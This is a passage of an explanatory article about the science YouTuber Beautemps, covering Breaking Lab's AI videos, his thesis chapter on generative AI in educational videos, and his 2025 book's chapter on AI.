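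Beautemps says that the presenter is an important reason why people engage with a topic. His survey supports this for when people choose a video, at least among fans of science channels. His other two studies give much less reason to keep the presenter on screen once the video is running. A video maker could reasonably open with a familiar face, switch to a full-screen animation for the difficult part, and bring the presenter back when there is something to point at.

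## How AI became a recurring subject of his work, to 2026

Breaking Lab was covering artificial intelligence at least three years before ChatGPT came out. Its earliest AI video that can be dated is the one on immortality, which TÜV Nord mentioned in October 2019 without saying what the channel concluded.

Beautemps also included AI in the survey of science viewers he ran that autumn. He asked which subjects especially interested them and listed nine, including artificial intelligence, physics, history and space, in a questionnaire he later reprinted in his thesis. Viewers had helped with the questions, so AI was probably already a familiar topic among fans of German science channels.

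Written sources describe only two other Breaking Lab videos about AI, one on face recognition and one on ChatGPT. Given how often the channel publishes, there are probably many more.

The face recognition video appears in TU Dresden's *Ressourcen für den Unterricht*, a list of teaching materials. According to its title, the video covers both how to program face recognition with AI and state surveillance. The list gives no date or presenter, so the video could come from the years when Philip Häusser, an AI researcher, was still a host.

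The two subjects belong together because of how the technology works. A neural network turns each photograph of a face into a long list of numbers. During training, it learns to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To identify someone, the software searches a database for the list closest to that of the new picture. A phone only has to check its owner's face, but a government with cameras in public places and a database of identity photographs can use the same method to name people as they walk past.

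### A plan for an AI that measures learning

According to an older Premium Speakers profile, Beautemps also planned to develop an AI as part of his research at the University of Cologne. It would analyse how people watch videos and how much they learn, to help him catalogue what makes a good educational video. The profile dates from when the channel had about 252,000 subscribers. If the channel grew steadily between its known milestones, it reached that size around the end of 2020, about two years before ChatGPT was released.

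The profile doesn't explain how the system would have worked. One way would be to record where each viewer pauses, rewinds, looks or gives up, and to test the same people before and after the video. A model could then be trained to predict the learning gain from the viewing record. If its predictions were accurate, it could estimate how much other viewers had learned without testing them.

In his thesis, Beautemps cites eye-tracking studies by Becker and colleagues, who could predict from people's gaze whether they would solve a task such as reading information off a graph. The predictions worked only when the researchers measured gaze on small, relevant parts of the picture. Gaze on a whole diagram or question had no significant relationship with performance.

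Beautemps almost certainly didn't build the system as part of his doctorate. The thesis describes no such AI, and his data would have had far too little variety to train one. His two studies with learning tests used only three videos in total, too few for a model to learn which features make a video good, however many people watch them. His list of tools includes ChatGPT and Google's AI model Gemini, but he doesn't say what he used them for.

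He did produce the catalogue, as 17 rules for video makers, but he got them from a questionnaire. His current Premium Speakers profile still describes the AI as the aim of ongoing research, but that text is probably outdated, like the page's line about his unfinished thesis. No published account describes a finished system.

### ChatGPT and after

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Breaking Lab explained it in a video within about five months. Schenk (2023) recommended the video in *ChatGPT*, an article published on 3 May in an online magazine run by the insurer Ergo. The article quotes the channel's description of the video but does not give the video's title or date.

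According to the description, warnings, funny tricks and tips on making money with ChatGPT seemed to be everywhere, while the technology behind it "often comes up a bit short". Beautemps gave much the same reason for making his heat-pump video.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text. It writes an answer in small steps:

- The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
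- It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the network adjusts the numbers to fit the context. "Bank" ends up with different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan".
- The network calculates how likely each possible token is to come next.
- The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

OpenAI also trained the model on people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful. But none of the steps above checks whether a statement is true, so a fluent answer can be wrong.

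According to the description, the video would also show what AI could not yet do "and may never be able to do". That is the boldest claim on record for any of the channel's AI videos, but Schenk quotes no examples, so it is impossible to tell whether it has proved accurate. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since then, so the video's list of limits is best read as a description of AI in early 2023.

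AI seems likely to have become a more frequent topic on Breaking Lab after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since the channel follows public debate. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have published a count of its AI videos in the years before and after the release. One video about ChatGPT isn't enough evidence of a rise, as nearly every technology channel covered ChatGPT that winter and Breaking Lab had covered AI before.

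The change is clearer in his talks. The older Premium Speakers profile lists five topics, including hydrogen cars and why schools should show more YouTube videos, and none is about AI. The current profile, probably from 2026, also lists five, and two are about AI. One is about whether AI really makes people more creative. The other, "LongLifeLearning", is about the "irreplaceable role of human learning in the age of AI". The talk on YouTube in schools is no longer listed.

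An agency offers talks it thinks companies will book, so the new list also reflects client demand. The titles reveal little about his arguments. The one on creativity is a question, and the other asserts that human learning is irreplaceable without giving a reason. The reason could be that people still need to learn in order to check what an AI tells them, or simply that they value knowing things for themselves.

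### What his thesis expects from generative AI

The title of his 2024 thesis mentions "AI-driven educational videos", but none of its three studies tested one. He discusses generative AI for about three pages at the end. AI also helped motivate the third study, on presenters inside animations. Beautemps notes that AI tools and apps such as TikTok had made it much easier to place a person in front of any background, even without a green screen. Videos that combine a presenter with an animation were therefore becoming more common, and he wanted to know whether they helped people learn.

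His short history of the technology begins in 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks. In this method, one neural network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until, ideally, the fakes are indistinguishable from real images. The method was an important step, but generative models existed before 2014, and the best-known tools he lists work differently. ChatGPT predicts the next token, and OpenAI's video generator Sora starts with random noise and removes it step by step.

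Beautemps also wrote that AI could generate consistent videos several minutes long, with frames that followed one another in a physically logical way. This overstated what AI could do in 2024. When OpenAI presented Sora that February, it said the videos could be up to one minute long and acknowledged that the model got the physics wrong in simple events such as breaking glass.

AI-generated video has since become common. In *Generative AI videos*, a December 2025 fact check for the German broadcaster DW, Thoms and Ditter (2025) described such clips as flooding people's feeds and explained how to spot them. But a clip can fool viewers and still get the physics wrong, which is a serious problem for a physics teacher. If an AI video showed a heavy ball landing clearly before a light one, most viewers would believe it because they already expect that result.

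#### Generated presenters

There was little research on AI in educational videos when Beautemps wrote the chapter, as he acknowledges. He cites a 2023 study by Leiker and colleagues, who found no difference in learning between a video with an AI-generated presenter and one with a real person. He was not surprised, because generated characters look more and more realistic.

His own study of Newton's laws suggests another explanation, because feeling close to the presenter had almost no relationship with how much people learned. If that holds more widely, using an artificial presenter, even one that doesn't look very realistic, should make little difference to learning from a single video.

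Beautemps is more interested in whether it matters to learners that the person on screen is real, and whether knowing this has a long-term effect on the relationship. A test would have to follow people over many videos and tell only some of them that the presenter was artificial. The answer also matters for his own job, because if viewers don't care, a company could run a science channel without anyone like him.

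He also cites a 2024 study by Chen and Wu, in which AI-generated videos of poems reduced learners' cognitive load compared with text and pictures in books. This is weak evidence for AI, because the videos differed from the books in both medium and use of AI. Human-made videos of the same poems might have helped just as much.

#### Videos that respond to the viewer

Beautemps thinks these uses are a small part of what generative AI could do. He expects it to make videos cheap enough to tailor to particular groups, so understanding each audience would become more important. In the long term, he hopes for videos that respond to an individual viewer.

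He considers the lack of interaction one of the biggest weaknesses of learning from videos. A video can include a quiz, but it can't react properly to an answer unless someone has filmed a separate continuation for each possible answer. Five questions in a row with three possible answers each would require 363 continuations (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243).

Language models could get around this. Learners can already ask a chatbot questions or have it test them, but Beautemps points out that a written chat lacks video's advantage of letting people take in spoken words and pictures together. OpenAI had given ChatGPT a voice in 2023, so part of this gap had already closed. He suggests that AI could generate the reply as a video instead. Someone who thinks summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun would then get a clip about that mistake. He suggests this could later happen in virtual reality.

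The proposal makes good sense as teaching, since a tutor who knows what a pupil has misunderstood can skip everything else. The evidence is indirect, though. Beautemps relies on Richard Hake's 1998 comparison of physics courses, in which students learned more in interactive courses, but those students discussed problems with classmates and teachers. Separate experiments are needed to test whether conversation with a machine works as well.

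The bigger difficulty is accuracy, which the chapter doesn't discuss. Breaking Lab's team can check a script before publishing the video, and thousands of viewers can point out mistakes afterwards. When an AI makes a video on the spot for one person, nobody else sees it, and that person is badly placed to notice errors because they are watching to learn the subject. Listing sources would help only a little, since most viewers in his survey didn't check them.

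His most practical suggestion is to give an AI the research on educational videos and let it revise scripts. It could, for example, check a draft against his 17 rules. This is easy to try, and a person still reads the result before anyone films it. But the rules reflect the tastes of science fans, so an AI that applied them to every script could make videos more alike without appealing to anyone else.

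Beautemps ends the thesis by saying that, despite the "imminent challenges of AI", there is "a glimmer of hope" that it will improve digital education and open it to far more people. He doesn't say what the challenges are. Wider access is plausible because private tutoring is expensive and another conversation with a chatbot costs very little. But a free AI tutor could, like the science channels in his survey, mainly attract people who are already interested.

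### The 2025 book

His book *Unsere Zukunft neu denken* ("Rethinking our future") came out on 26 February 2025, with Doris Mendlewitsch as a contributor. Fischer Verlage's description, titled *Rethinking Our Future*, includes the same question as his talk, whether AI will really make us more creative, but doesn't answer it.

The last chapter is about AI. According to the table of contents on the website of the bookseller Lehmanns, its title describes AI as a fundamental change in all areas of life, but at 32 pages it is the shortest of the five chapters on particular subjects. The chapter on food has 54 pages. The other chapters mostly cover individual inventions and methods, such as folded DNA, vertical farms and a plant in Iceland that removes carbon dioxide from the air. The section titles in the AI chapter are about people instead, and none mentions creativity. They are "AI and me", "Does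 AI make us superfluous?", "The AI dilemma", "Interactions between human and machine" and "AI and us".

Whether AI makes people more creative depends partly on whether one considers individual writers or writers as a group. A writer who is short of ideas may well produce a better story with a chatbot's help. But if thousands of writers ask the same chatbot, their stories could become more alike, leaving readers with less variety even though each writer benefits.

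Fischer Verlage names Bill Gates, a vice-president of Google and the head of Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovations among the people Beautemps interviewed. The publisher doesn't say which of them talked about AI. The Google executive seems the likeliest, but the publisher doesn't give that person's name or field. If the AI chapter draws on this interview, its source works for a company that sells AI and has an interest in how people see it. Beautemps may not share his interviewees' opinions.

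The views he has clearly stated himself are narrower. He wrote in his thesis that better and more accessible education is a benefit of AI, and he told Krauß that AI was worsening the danger of disinformation. In the thesis, he takes no position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or how governments should regulate it, and a section title like "The AI dilemma" isn't enough to infer one.

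The benefit and the danger he names both come from AI's ability to make convincing videos cheaply, whether a video about the seasons is accurate or false. Media skills, his remedy for disinformation, are harder to apply when the video is new, answers the viewer's own question and has a presenter who doesn't exist.
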